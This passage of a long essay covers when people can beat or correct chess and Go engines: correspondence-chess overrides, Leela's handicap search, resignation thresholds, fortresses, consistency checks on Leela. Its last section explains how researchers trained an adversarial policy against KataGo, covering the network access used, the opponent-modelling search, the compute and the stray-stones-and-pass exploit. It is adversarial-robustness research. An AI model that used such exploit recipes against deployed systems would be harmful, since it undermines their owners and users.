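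In terms of the efficiency test, the engines' estimate of the castling line was too high, and a person who understood the blockade could say so beforehand. The engines did not overrate 21.Rb5 in the same way, so the error also led them to the wrong move. White's win does not prove that 21.Rb5 wins by force, since Black may have missed a better defence. But Cruzado Duenas had a correspondence rating of 2594 and could use engines, so any such defence was at least hard to find.

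Edwards's claim concerns the engines of the time, before neural networks, and his paper does not test 21.Rb5 on a current one. Anyone with Stockfish could do so by giving it the position after Black's 20th move and recording whether it ranks 21.Rb5 above castling, and after how long. Entering the rook move first would instead test whether the engine can confirm a person's idea, which is easier than finding it.

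### A short line that engines skipped

Engines search unpromising moves less deeply, so they can miss even a short sequence if its first move looks bad. Edwards exploited this weakness in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion.

On move 12 Edwards moved his bishop to d3. Engines rejected the move because the obvious replies seemed to trap White's knight four moves later. But White's 16th move in that line is a bishop sacrifice on h7 that exposes Black's king and wins. The sacrifice comes only nine half-moves (moves by one side) after the start of the line, well within the search depth of 2017 engines. Edwards (2023) reports in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* that his engine still rejected the idea for days. When he entered the moves up to the sacrifice and restarted the analysis, the engine evaluated the position as winning for White, but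 only at very high depth. Lobanov saw the danger after White's 14th move and changed course, but still lost.

Edwards had good reason to look for this move because he had written a long book about the bishop sacrifice on h7 and knew from experience which positions deserved a second look. That experience raised *p* in the calculation for overriding the engine, and restarting the engine from later positions in the line protected him in most cases where his instinct was wrong.

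Edwards describes a similar process in a 2014 game against Trygve Hagen. White's usual choices were to castle on either side or leave the king in the centre. Edwards instead brought a rook into play along the fourth rank and walked his king to the queenside. Engines evaluated the plan favourably only when he gave them positions from much later in it. He won that game too, but he does not report how many of his ideas failed when he tested them, so we cannot work out his success rate from these games.

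### A plan that ran out of moves

In the 32nd world final, Edwards tried to repeat this success against neural-network engines. He chose an unusual opening against Sergey Osipov to reach a fixed pawn structure in which he could manoeuvre for a long time. On move 10 he made a knight move that his long-term plan needed, although his engines disliked it.

White planned to force Black's queenside pawns forward until one of them reached b3, on White's side of the board. White's king could then shelter in the corner while both rooks moved to the g-file and a pawn advance broke open Black's kingside. Edwards considered this last stage an easy win. Osipov pushed his a-pawn on move 29, as White wanted. After another pawn move on move 33, neither player moved a pawn for 37 moves, until Osipov advanced his b-pawn to b5 on move 71.

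Edwards ran his engines for five days or more on each move of the long manoeuvre. They gave more than a dozen moves the same evaluation throughout, and he concluded that they could not form the plan or assess it, but they helped him work out where each piece should stand.

The b-pawn still had two squares to go, and Edwards believed he could force it to b4, but only by manoeuvring for more than fifty moves. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Edwards changed plans, opened the position on move 79 and drew on move 119. Although he calls the game "the one that got away", his magazine article gives a more hopeful reason for the change: Black's king and queen were awkwardly placed.

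The game is weak evidence that the engines were wrong. If Edwards could not complete the plan within the fifty-move limit, many moves may have led to a draw, as the equal evaluations suggested. In that case, his plan was one of many equally good ways to play on, though it gave Osipov problems that a random choice among the same moves might not have. Edwards would need a winning line that respects the fifty-move rule to show that the engines had missed a win.

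His two accounts from 2023 also differ in tone. In the magazine he insists that his new ideas were "computer checked but human inspired" and that engines plan poorly in fixed structures, especially between the opening and the middlegame. When several moves have nearly equal scores, he advises studying grandmaster games with the same pawn structure instead of accepting the engine's top choice. He calls it a fantasy that anyone could draw with correspondence champions by running Stockfish on a laptop, and invites those who claim this to prove it. In the academic paper he places his wins against Cruzado Duenas and Lobanov in the period before neural-network engines and says that everything has changed since. His one long example from the later period is the draw with Osipov.

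### Grandmasters with a weaker engine

Two matches in 2014 tested whether a grandmaster's judgement could make up for a weaker program. The American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played four games against Stockfish 5 with help from a 2008 version of Rybka. A game record that ZirconiumX quotes in *GM and Rybka vs. Stockfish* dates the match to 19 July. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, Stockfish had no opening book, and Naroditsky could try out moves on his computer during play.

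Naroditsky (2014) recounts in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that he expected to be hard to beat when he played with Rybka against Stockfish. He lost the first three games and drew the fourth, in which he had given up on winning. In the first game he foresaw an advance of Stockfish's kingside pawns that Rybka missed. But Rybka also badly underestimated a pawn move on the other side of the board, and his one correct insight did not save the position.

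Naroditsky gives ratings of 3290 for Stockfish and about 3050 for Rybka. Under the Elo formula, Rybka alone would be expected to score 20% against Stockfish, or 0.8 points from four games. With Naroditsky's help, Rybka scored half a point.

Nakamura, also assisted by Rybka, played Stockfish on 23 August. Stockfish was a newer development build running on an eight-core Mac, again without an opening book. ChessNetwork's *Stockfish vs Hikaru Nakamura + Rybka* gives the same time limit as in Naroditsky's match. The Chessgames database page *Nakamura / Rybka* lists two games, a draw in 56 moves and a loss in 146. The two grandmasters together scored one point out of six, about what Rybka would be expected to score alone, given the engines' ratings.

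Six games are far too few to rule out a modest human contribution. The scores also do not show which of the team's moves were overrides or how much each one weakened its position, so they cannot be used to estimate *a*, *b* and *p*. They are evidence against the idea that a strong player can easily make up for a 240-point deficit in engine strength.

Nakamura also played without Rybka that day. In the last of the four games, Stockfish started a pawn down, according to ChessNetwork's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Stockfish minus b-pawn*. Such handicaps, called odds, raise a different doubt about engine moves.

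### Why a perfect opponent is the wrong assumption

The search described earlier evaluates each move as if the opponent will always make the best reply. From a level position, this does little harm against people, because moves that hold up against the best replies also do well against weaker ones. When an engine starts a knight or a rook down, every move loses against perfect play, so it picks the one that appears least bad. That may be to trade queens, even if this leaves a human opponent with an easy win.

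Let π(*r*) be the probability that a particular opponent chooses reply *r*, and let *U*(*m*, *r*) be the engine's expected score after its move *m* and that reply. The best move against this opponent has the highest value of

Σ over replies *r* of π(*r*) · *U*(*m*, *r*)

The ordinary search instead picks the move with the highest value against the opponent's best reply. Suppose an exchange of queens gives the engine 0.05 points whatever the opponent replies. A risky alternative gives it 0 points against one strong reply and 0.50 against any other, and this opponent finds the strong reply 70% of the time. The risky move is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15 points on average, but the ordinary search rates it at zero and exchanges queens.

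cosmobobak, the pseudonymous author of a leading chess engine, draws the same distinction. A player who merely avoids spoiling the theoretical result, choosing at random among the moves that preserve it, would let Stockfish draw easily. A player who maximised the expected score against Stockfish would be willing to make a theoretical mistake that Stockfish was sure to leave unpunished. He guesses that the two would be thousands of Elo points apart in results against Stockfish.

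Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo and later on the Leela handicap project, gives a practical example in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). Black had a choice between two losing moves, one that gave up a rook and one that allowed a brilliant checkmating combination. Kaufman preferred to allow the checkmate because even a grandmaster might miss it, whereas giving up the rook was like resigning. Engines normally rank giving up the rook higher because they score a forced checkmate as worse than any loss of material.

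The same reasoning can apply in games without a handicap. In the 2016 Candidates tournament for the correspondence title, Edwards rejected the engines' top-ranked ninth move against Arild Haugen because he knew how Haugen had answered a different one. He was predicting Haugen's play more than correcting the engines. He prepared an improvement three moves further on, which he thought gave him active play and a chance, though not a forced win. He won the game.

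### Smerdon's extra knight

Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster and economist, played six games against Komodo in April 2020. He had Black in every game, and Komodo started without a knight. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. Komodo was rated 3421 and Smerdon 2508, a gap that would give the engine an expected score of 99.5% without the handicap. About three-quarters of the people who made predictions expected Komodo to win. According to Smerdon's *Komodo vs Smerdon*, Kaufman expected Komodo to lose 4–2.

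Smerdon based part of his plan on how Komodo chose moves. Komodo would avoid an objectively weak move even when he had obviously not calculated the refutation, so he could stop calculating as soon as he felt that a continuation was good for him. If his intuition was right, Komodo would not enter the line. A human opponent might have noticed the bluff and taken the risk.

Smerdon blundered back his extra piece in the first game and lost, then won the other five. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, he describes exchanging queens early, once by giving up a pawn, and spending almost a third of his time in the third game on a single decision that forced simplification. He concluded that the objectively strongest moves were not necessarily his best choice. In all three games on the second day, he played the Stonewall Dutch, an opening that locks the centre with pawns and leaves few opportunities for tactics.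 In Doggers's *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, Kaufman concluded that a full knight was too much to give a grandmaster at that speed.

### How Leela learned to play from behind

Developers around Leela have since specialized in handicap play. They began with ordinary networks and Contempt, a setting that makes the engine play as though its opponent were weaker. This worked tolerably with a knight missing, but the play got worse as more pieces were removed. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that missing bishops were a particular problem. The network played as if they were still there and neglected the pawn weaknesses their absence created. Its training games had all started with a full set of pieces, so such positions were unfamiliar.

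The developers then trained the network further on knight-odds games between the existing program with Contempt and an engine set up to imitate strong human play. The new network learned which positions were difficult for that kind of opponent, including some that a perfect opponent would win easily. In an unofficial match at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, the network gave the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman a knight and won 14 games, drew two and lost two, according to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024). The best earlier record that Marcogio9 gives against grandmasters at this handicap and speed was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses.

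The resulting style looks odd to chess players. Sadler, an English grandmaster, observes that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in these games than playing the best moves, and that the engine often has to accept falling even further behind. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange and choosing pawn structures that people have rarely seen. A player as strong as Leela would probably punish the retreat.

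Changing the network did not remove the search's assumption of a strong opponent. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured the effect of this assumption in games where the engine played a fixed opponent and started without its queen. With the ordinary search, more computation at first raised the engine's winning rate and then lowered it.

| Visits per move | Wins, ordinary search | Wins, search-contempt |
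|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With more visits, the ordinary search finds better replies for the opponent as well as better moves for itself. It then rejects traps that the real opponent would have fallen into. Joshi's method, search-contempt, searches normally at the engine's own turns. At each position where the opponent is to move, it searches normally only up to a set number of visits. It then freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies and draws all later visits from those proportions:

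probability of reply *r* = early visits to *r* / all early visits

If deeper search shows that a plausible reply is a blunder, the simulated opponent still plays it as often as before. The engine can thus search deeply for its own moves while modeling an opponent who searches only shallowly. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 Elo points to the Leela handicap programs' strength in online games against people.

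### Results against titled players

By late 2025, an extra rook was no longer a safe advantage in blitz, even for grandmasters. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura lost a match at rook odds to Leela by 9.5 to 4.5, although he had White in eight of the 14 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives results against other leading players and from a slower event on 29 November, where prize money encouraged the human players to play seriously.

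| Engine and handicap | Opponents | Time per player | Engine's wins, draws, losses | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, knight | Smerdon | 15 min + 10 s | 1, 0, 5 | 17% |
| Leela, knight | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Leela, rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Leela, rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

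The developers estimate that players at rook odds performed about 600 points better in the slow games than in blitz. Even with the extra time, nobody beat Leela in Jerusalem with an accuracy score below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. The developers estimate that a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even in slow games at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds.

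Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (March 2026) describes a harder test, in which Leela played without its queen and the human player without a knight. The organisers offered $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored more than 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, with three minutes per player, so the organisers added an extra second per move. In more than 400 further games against masters and grandmasters, only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. He had a losing record on his first day and credited his success to earlier practice against the queen-odds program.

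### An instrumental failure, or a different goal?

Smerdon's win does not by itself show that Komodo chose its moves badly, because Komodo started a knight down and perhaps no program of the time could have done much better. Evidence of a fault comes from comparing strategies that start with the same handicap. Leela's result against Lenderman is suggestive, but Leela ran on different hardware and faced a different opponent. Joshi's figures are stronger evidence, because a search that allowed for the opponent's mistakes won far more often with the same number of visits.

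Whether this counts as an instrumental failure depends on *U*, the goal by which we judge the engine. If the goal is the best result it can guarantee against perfect play, an engine that starts a knight down cannot make a mistake, because every move loses against perfect play. But this goal also gives the engine no reason to prefer one move to another. Nor is it what Komodo's team wanted, since Kaufman changed the program's openings between the two days of the match to avoid one that made Smerdon's task easier.

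If the goal is to score as many points as possible against the person at the board, ordinary engines are inefficient in handicap games relative to the people who built the Leela programs. That goal is a more sensible standard for a match than theoretical correctness, since players receive points for results. The people who built the Leela programs expected the ordinary engines' fault, devised a better strategy and carried it out. Smerdon showed something narrower, because he predicted how Komodo would behave and used the prediction to save time, but could not have played Komodo's side better unaided.

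An engine that models its opponent becomes vulnerable to opponents who do not fit the model. Leela's handicap programs treat the opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so they often allow a draw by repetition when they are far behind. A draw is a good result against a grandmaster, but Leela would probably outplay a weaker player if the game continued. The developers say that weaker players accept these draws while stronger ones play on. The Jerusalem results do not show this pattern, since titled players drew five of their 17 rook-odds games and the others drew three of 14. But participants in the 2026 challenge also found draws fairly easy to get. A weaker player who is content with a draw can therefore predict, before the game starts, a mistake that Leela is likely to make.

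## Resigning on an engine's evaluation

When Leela's handicap programs accept a draw, they give up the chance of a win because their evaluation makes that chance look small. A player who resigns gives up everything on the same kind of evidence. Let *q* be the score that the player can expect from playing on, and *c* the cost of playing on, measured in points. For a program in training, the cost is computing time. For a person, it may be the energy needed for tomorrow's game. Resigning makes sense only if

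*q* < *c*

The player doesn't know *q* and has to rely on an estimate of it. If the position is a draw, resigning loses half a point. It also ends the game, so the player may never learn that the estimate was wrong.

### From a score to a decision to stop

Chess engines traditionally give their scores in pawns, so +2 means that White's advantage is worth about two extra pawns. Developers can turn a score *x* into a probability by fitting a curve to the results of a great many games, for example

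P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp((*a* − *x*)/*b*))

Here *a* is the score at which the engine wins half its games, and *b* sets how quickly its chances change around that point. The same formula with −*x* in place of *x* gives the probability of a loss, and the remaining probability is that of a draw. Since late 2022, Stockfish's developers have scaled its scores so that *a* is 1. If *b* is 0.2, an engine with a score of +1.4 wins 88% of its games and draws 12%, for an average of 0.94 points per game. At +0.6, it wins only 12% and draws nearly all the rest.

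*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026), which examines a change to the repetition rule, uses a different conversion and treats a lead of four pawns as certain to win. The probability also depends on who is playing. In *On the accuracy of winrates*, dfan explains that AlphaGo Zero's win rate is meant to be the share of games it would win against itself from that position. A player with a low win rate may have a much better chance than that against a weaker opponent.

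AlphaZero-type networks estimate the result directly, with no conversion from pawns, as a value *v* between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. The expected score is (1 + *v*)/2, so a value of −0.9 means an expected score of 5%.

To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned only from self-play, resigned when the value of the position and the value of its best move both fell below a threshold. To find out how often this was a mistake, DeepMind switched resignation off in 10% of the training games and played them to the end. It counted the games in which a player fell below the threshold but still won, and automatically adjusted the threshold to keep the share of such mistakes below 5%.

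When an engine resigns, the game ends before anyone can see whether it was really lost, so DeepMind played a large sample of games to the end. It generated 25,000 games at a time, so the sample was about 2,500 games per batch. If all of those games counted towards the estimate, a 5% error rate would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. But a type of position that arises once in 10,000 games would turn up in the sample only about once every four batches. The same network also played both sides, so if it misjudged a position, both sides might miss the moves that would have exposed the mistake. KataGo, which was trained in a similar way, can still rate its chance of winning as high when an amateur is about to capture one of its largest groups.

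### Stopping games between engines

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) also ends many games on evaluations, but the organisers' software, rather than a player, stops the game. Under rules that TCEC published around the end of 2018, a side won if both engines gave it an advantage of at least 10 pawns for five consecutive moves. From move 35, the game was a draw if both engines' scores stayed within 0.08 pawns of zero for five moves. A capture or a pawn move restarted this count.

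Two years later the organisers dropped the rule for wins. According to *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20*, decisive games then ran to checkmate or until only six pieces remained, when exact results were available. The draw rule stayed, with a wider band of 0.15 pawns, and it still ends a large share of games. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that 47% of the games in that final were drawn and the draw rule ended 44%. In a lower division a few months later, the rule ended 48.9% of games, according to *Season 28 league 2 statistics* (2025).

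The forum thread *TCEC* (MikeGL, 2021) discusses a typical case, a January 2021 game in which Leela had White against Stockfish. The software declared a draw after White's 44th move, when each side still had a queen and a rook. Stockfish had given 0.00 for several moves. Leela's last five scores were 0.13, 0.13, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.14, so the game would have continued under the older band of 0.08.

MikeGL found the position interesting and wanted to see it played out. Uri Blass, another contributor, called it unfair to let the competitors' own evaluations decide, and pointed out that even a score of 0.00 doesn't guarantee a draw, because players can still make mistakes. A third replied that very few stopped games would have had a winner, especially between the strongest engines. He gave no count, but the organisers could estimate one as DeepMind did, by letting a random tenth of such games continue.

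Requiring both engines to agree protects the result from one engine's evaluation error, unless the other engine makes the same error. Shared errors are a real possibility now that Stockfish's developers train its network on positions scored by Leela.

### Right on average, wrong in one kind of position

An engine is well calibrated if its estimates are right on average. Among all the positions in which it gives White an expected score of 90%, for example, White should score 90%. In the notation used for epistemic efficiency, calibration requires

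E[ *V* − *v* | *v* ] = 0

Epistemic efficiency is stricter than calibration. It requires the engine's average error to be zero given everything the observer knows, including whatever they recognise in the position, so a well-calibrated engine can still be inefficient.

Suppose the engine gives White an expected score of 90% in each of 1,000 positions, and White does score 900 points from them. Fifty of the positions are fortresses, which Black always draws, so White gets 25 points from those and 875 from the other 950, or 92.1%. The engine's estimate is therefore 40 percentage points too high in the fortresses and about 2 percentage points too low in the rest. These errors cancel over all 1,000 positions, so a calibration check on the whole set doesn't detect them.

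Now suppose that Black resigns whenever the engine gives Black 10% or less. Black loses all 100 points that were available. A player who could recognise a fortress before resigning would play on in these 50 games and resign the other 950, which would save 25 points. A quarter of the points Black loses by resigning therefore come from a twentieth of the games.

### A queen that cannot win

Fortresses are the best-studied class of this kind in chess. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) describes one from an endgame manual by the trainer Mark Dvoretsky. White can capture Black's queen with a knight, and Black recaptures with a pawn. White then has a queen against a bishop, but Black can give up a pawn to close the remaining gaps in the pawn structure and keep the queen out. The engines of the time all took the queen. Rybka's score for the resulting fortress stayed between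 6.74 and 6.80 pawns in White's favour at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. The position is a draw, but the conversion that treats a four-pawn advantage as a certain win counts it as won for White.

The wrong estimate also led the engine playing White to take the black queen, which turned a winning position into a draw. Dvoretsky gives a plan that wins by leaving the black queen where it is. White moves its own queen to d2, walks the king up to a4 and brings the knight round to b3, and can then win a pawn. A reader of Dvoretsky's book could have identified the engine's mistake in advance.

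Guid and Bratko noticed that when an engine is really winning, deeper search normally finds progress and the score climbs. In a fortress there is no progress to find, so the score stays high but flat, and several different moves tend to get the same score. They tested Rybka and Houdini on 12 of Dvoretsky's fortresses, and the scores levelled off in all of them. A person who doesn't understand chess well enough to see the fortress could still use this pattern as a reason to distrust the score.

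A flat score does not prove that a position can't be won. In another of Dvoretsky's positions, the scores of the leading moves also stayed flat up to a depth of 20 half-moves, but White can win by sacrificing two of the last three pawns. Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at depth 30. When Guid and Bratko made it compute an exact score for every legal move, which takes much longer, it ranked the sacrifice first from depth 17. They also mention an older version of Rybka that gave the same score, 4.92, to every winning position with king and rook against king. With a search of 10 half-moves, it failed to deliver checkmate within the fifty-move limit in 19 of 100 games. The score correctly showed which side should win but didn't help the program choose a move. Guid and Bratko did not run their test on a comparable set of won positions, so their results don't show how often the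 method would mistake a win for a draw.

Programmers have found it hard to write this knowledge into an engine. A contributor to the forum thread *Endgame fortress handling* argues that there are too many types of fortress to describe each one in the evaluation, and prefers a test based on the search. The test would check whether the score rises by at least half a pawn as the search deepens, because the score changes slightly even in a fortress as pieces shuffle.

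*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested later engines on 53 positions, including some of Guid and Bratko's fortresses and variations on two puzzles by the physicist Roger Penrose. In the best-known Penrose puzzle, Black has an enormous advantage in material, but the queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. An engine passed a position if its estimate after searching was close enough to the true result.

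| Program | Correct, 2 minutes per position | Correct, 20 minutes per position |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal, a Stockfish derivative | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero, full training | 41% | 45% |

AlphaZero used a fixed number of search steps equivalent to these times. The positions were chosen because they confuse engines, so the failure rates don't measure how often engines go wrong in ordinary games. But Zahavy and colleagues say that people can solve most such puzzles, which makes the engines inefficient relative to those people on these positions. Stockfish 15 dates from 2022, and current versions may well do better, given the improvements in version 18.

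Experiments with a smaller, more quickly trained AlphaZero help explain the failures. It got only 4% of the positions right. In the main Penrose puzzle, the network alone predicted a win for White and the search predicted a loss, though the correct result is a draw. The team then trained another copy, starting half its self-play games from the puzzle positions without giving it the solutions. It got 96% right. The program could therefore learn to judge these positions, but its ordinary training games had hardly ever reached them.

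The program's learning was also quite specific. After training on 36 positions picked at random, it got 88% of the other 17 right. When it instead trained on everything except one Penrose puzzle and all its variations, it got only 12% of those right. It had learned to judge positions similar to those it had trained on, whereas a person who understands why one blocked position is drawn can often recognise an unfamiliar one.

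### Two evaluations of one position

Fortresses are easy to count as errors because people know the right answer. In most positions nobody does, but it is still possible to catch an engine contradicting itself. If two positions must have the same true value *V* and the engine evaluates them as *v*₁ and *v*₂, then

|*v*₁ − *V*| + |*v*₂ − *V*| ≥ |*v*₁ − *v*₂|

so at least one evaluation is wrong by half the difference or more.

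Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela, with 400 visits per evaluation. They swapped White's and Black's set-ups. They compared evaluations before and after a forced move (the only legal one), and before and after the move Leela recommended. They also rotated and reflected boards without pawns or castling rights, where direction makes no difference. The table gives the share of positions in which the expected score changed by more than the stated number of percentage points.

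| Change | Positions | Over 2.5 | Over 12.5 | Over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions appeared in only 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, or about 180. The rates for rotated boards look worse partly because Fluri and his colleagues tried seven transformations of each board and recorded the largest difference. Those boards were also artificial, while the others came from real games. In one of the real games, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After the researchers played that move, the estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

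Searching with eight times as many visits reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with a program that generated new positions from those where Leela's evaluations were most inconsistent, they found up to nine times as many large failures. They also found failures of every type in Stockfish, both with its neural network and with its old handwritten evaluation, although most of its evaluations were consistent.

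Whether these contradictions make Leela inefficient depends on whom it is compared with. Someone who looks at a single board has no obvious way to tell whether Leela's number is too high or too low, but someone who can also run Leela on the rotated board does. If Leela gives White 60% on one board and 40% on the other, there is no reason to trust either orientation more, so 50% is the natural estimate and the 60% is probably too high. But this person has used twice as much computing time, so a fair comparison would be with Leela at 800 visits. The rook move is a more practical case, because anyone who entered it and let Leela search again would have avoided the blunder.

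Consistency checks can also miss a serious error entirely. Rotating a fortress doesn't make it easier to judge, and an engine that wrongly puts White 6.8 pawns ahead both before and after a move still passes the test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies rotation and mirror tests to language models that judge chess positions. It keeps a pair of boards only if Stockfish's evaluations of the two roughly agree, so it cannot serve as a new test of Stockfish.

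### Kasparov and Kramnik resign drawn positions

Kasparov and Kramnik each resigned a famous game against a machine without seeing its evaluation. Each had to infer from the machine's play how bad his position was.

In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue slowly squeezed Kasparov with positional play that he had not expected from a computer. He resigned after its 45th move. By the next day, analysts had found that he could apparently have drawn by moving his queen to e3, threatening perpetual check. Deep Blue had allowed this defence one move earlier by moving its king to the wrong square.

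Kasparov apparently trusted the machine not to overlook such a thing. We can write that reasoning down. Let *d* be the probability that the position contains a drawing defence, judged from the board alone, and let *m* be the probability that the machine would overlook such a defence and enter the position anyway. If it always enters positions without a defence, then the probability of a defence, once it has entered this one, is

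*d* · *m* / (*d* · *m* + 1 − *d*)

If *d* is 20% and *m* is 5%, this gives 1.2%, and looking for a defence seems hopeless. If *m* is 50%, it gives 11%, which justifies another half-hour at the board. Kasparov had little evidence about *m* because IBM had not let him study Deep Blue's recent games. Seeing its evaluation might not have helped him, since a program that misses a draw will also report too high a score.

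Kramnik knew his opponent far better after months of practice, but in the sixth game in Bahrain he too resigned a position that he could probably have drawn. The people who judged these two positions used engines far weaker than today's, and anyone could now check their conclusions with Stockfish.

Neither game shows that the program was inefficient relative to the man who resigned. Deep Blue's king move was a real mistake, but Kasparov didn't predict it or notice it at the time, and the analysts found it with hindsight. Both men who resigned had misjudged their own chances.

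Trusting an engine's moves is much safer now. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), neural-network engines almost removed the doubt about whether a recommended move was best, and players preparing for games turned from questioning the recommendations to understanding them. In the formula, *m* has become very small for most positions. It is likely to be larger in blocked positions, so a player who is a piece down behind a locked pawn chain has more reason than most to play on instead of resigning.

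## How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

The best Go programs have misjudged one kind of position badly enough to lose whole games, whereas a chess engine that misjudges a fortress usually loses only half a point. An opponent who knows the method can steer a Go program into such a position from an empty board. Only a few rules of Go are needed to understand how this works.

### The rules of Go

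Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones never move once placed. The empty points directly next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board.

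A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but a stone played into the last point of one eye has no liberties while the other is open. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is normally dead. Players usually leave dead stones where they are, because capturing them takes moves that are worth more elsewhere.

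Dead stones can come back to life if the group surrounding them is cut off and lacks two eyes. The two groups are then in a race, and the first to run out of liberties is captured. Players also fight over ko, a shape in which each side could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules require a player to move elsewhere before retaking.

Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring most programs use, each player gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. Go players number the moves of both sides together, so move 78 is White's 39th.

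### Errors that people already knew about

Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo in 2016 came in the fourth game, after he wedged a stone into the program's position on move 78. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, reported that AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, but its network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning at that point. The estimate didn't collapse until around move 87. Lee had found his move during play, for one particular position, and he lost the next game. His win didn't show anyone how to predict AlphaGo's next mistake.

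*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) lists several other weaknesses that were easier to predict, drawing largely on discussions with David Wu, who created KataGo. One is misreading ladders, often the first tactic a beginner learns. In a ladder, a player's stones run diagonally across the board, with only one sensible move for each side at every step, until they reach the edge or a friendly stone. This can take dozens of moves, and programs have misread ladders even with thousands of visits. Wu gave KataGo a hand-written routine that works ladders out. He also added one that counts liberties, because networks occasionally overlooked that a very large group was a move or two from capture.

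The attack on KataGo grew out of an artificial position that Michael Dennis, a member of the team, devised to probe the program. The paper describes a position of this kind, in which Black can win just by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. Yet when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. No real game would reach such a position, so the team looked for an attack that worked from the first move.

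### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained an adversarial policy, a player that learns only to beat one particular opponent, against a fixed KataGo network called the victim.

The team could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but could not use the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has that much access. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

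In ordinary self-play, the search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the program itself would. That assumption fails when the opponent is a different program. The adversary's search therefore followed the usual formula at its own turns, but at KataGo's turns it drew a reply *r* at random, with

probability of reply *r* = *P*(*r*)

where *P*(*r*) is the probability that KataGo's own network gives to the move. Search-contempt, the method that improved Leela's handicap play, later used a similar idea.

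This is an exact model of KataGo playing without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength with search. The team also tested a version that ran a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's simulated turns. If KataGo uses 4,096 visits, the adversary's search then needs roughly 4,096 times as much compute, so the team used the simpler model for most experiments.

The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent, so the team first trained it against a small, early version of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move, requiring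 the adversary to win 75% of its games before each increase.

Training the final adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a graphics processor that researchers often use as a unit of computation. Training KataGo took at least 15,881, so the adversary needed less than 14% as much. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but many took a lot of computation because KataGo was searching so deeply. The adversary's network was also small, using about a fiftieth as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

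### Winning by passing

The first adversary, trained with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won in a much odder way. It took one corner of the board and let KataGo spread over the rest. It then placed a few stones inside KataGo's area and passed. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed too, and the game ended.

Two human players would agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, giving KataGo an easy win. The experiment used Tromp-Taylor computer rules, which leave such stones on the board unless an algorithm can prove that they are dead however play continues. An empty region counts for a player only if no opposing stone borders it. Because of the stray stones, most of KataGo's territory therefore counted for neither player, and the adversary won with the points in its corner.

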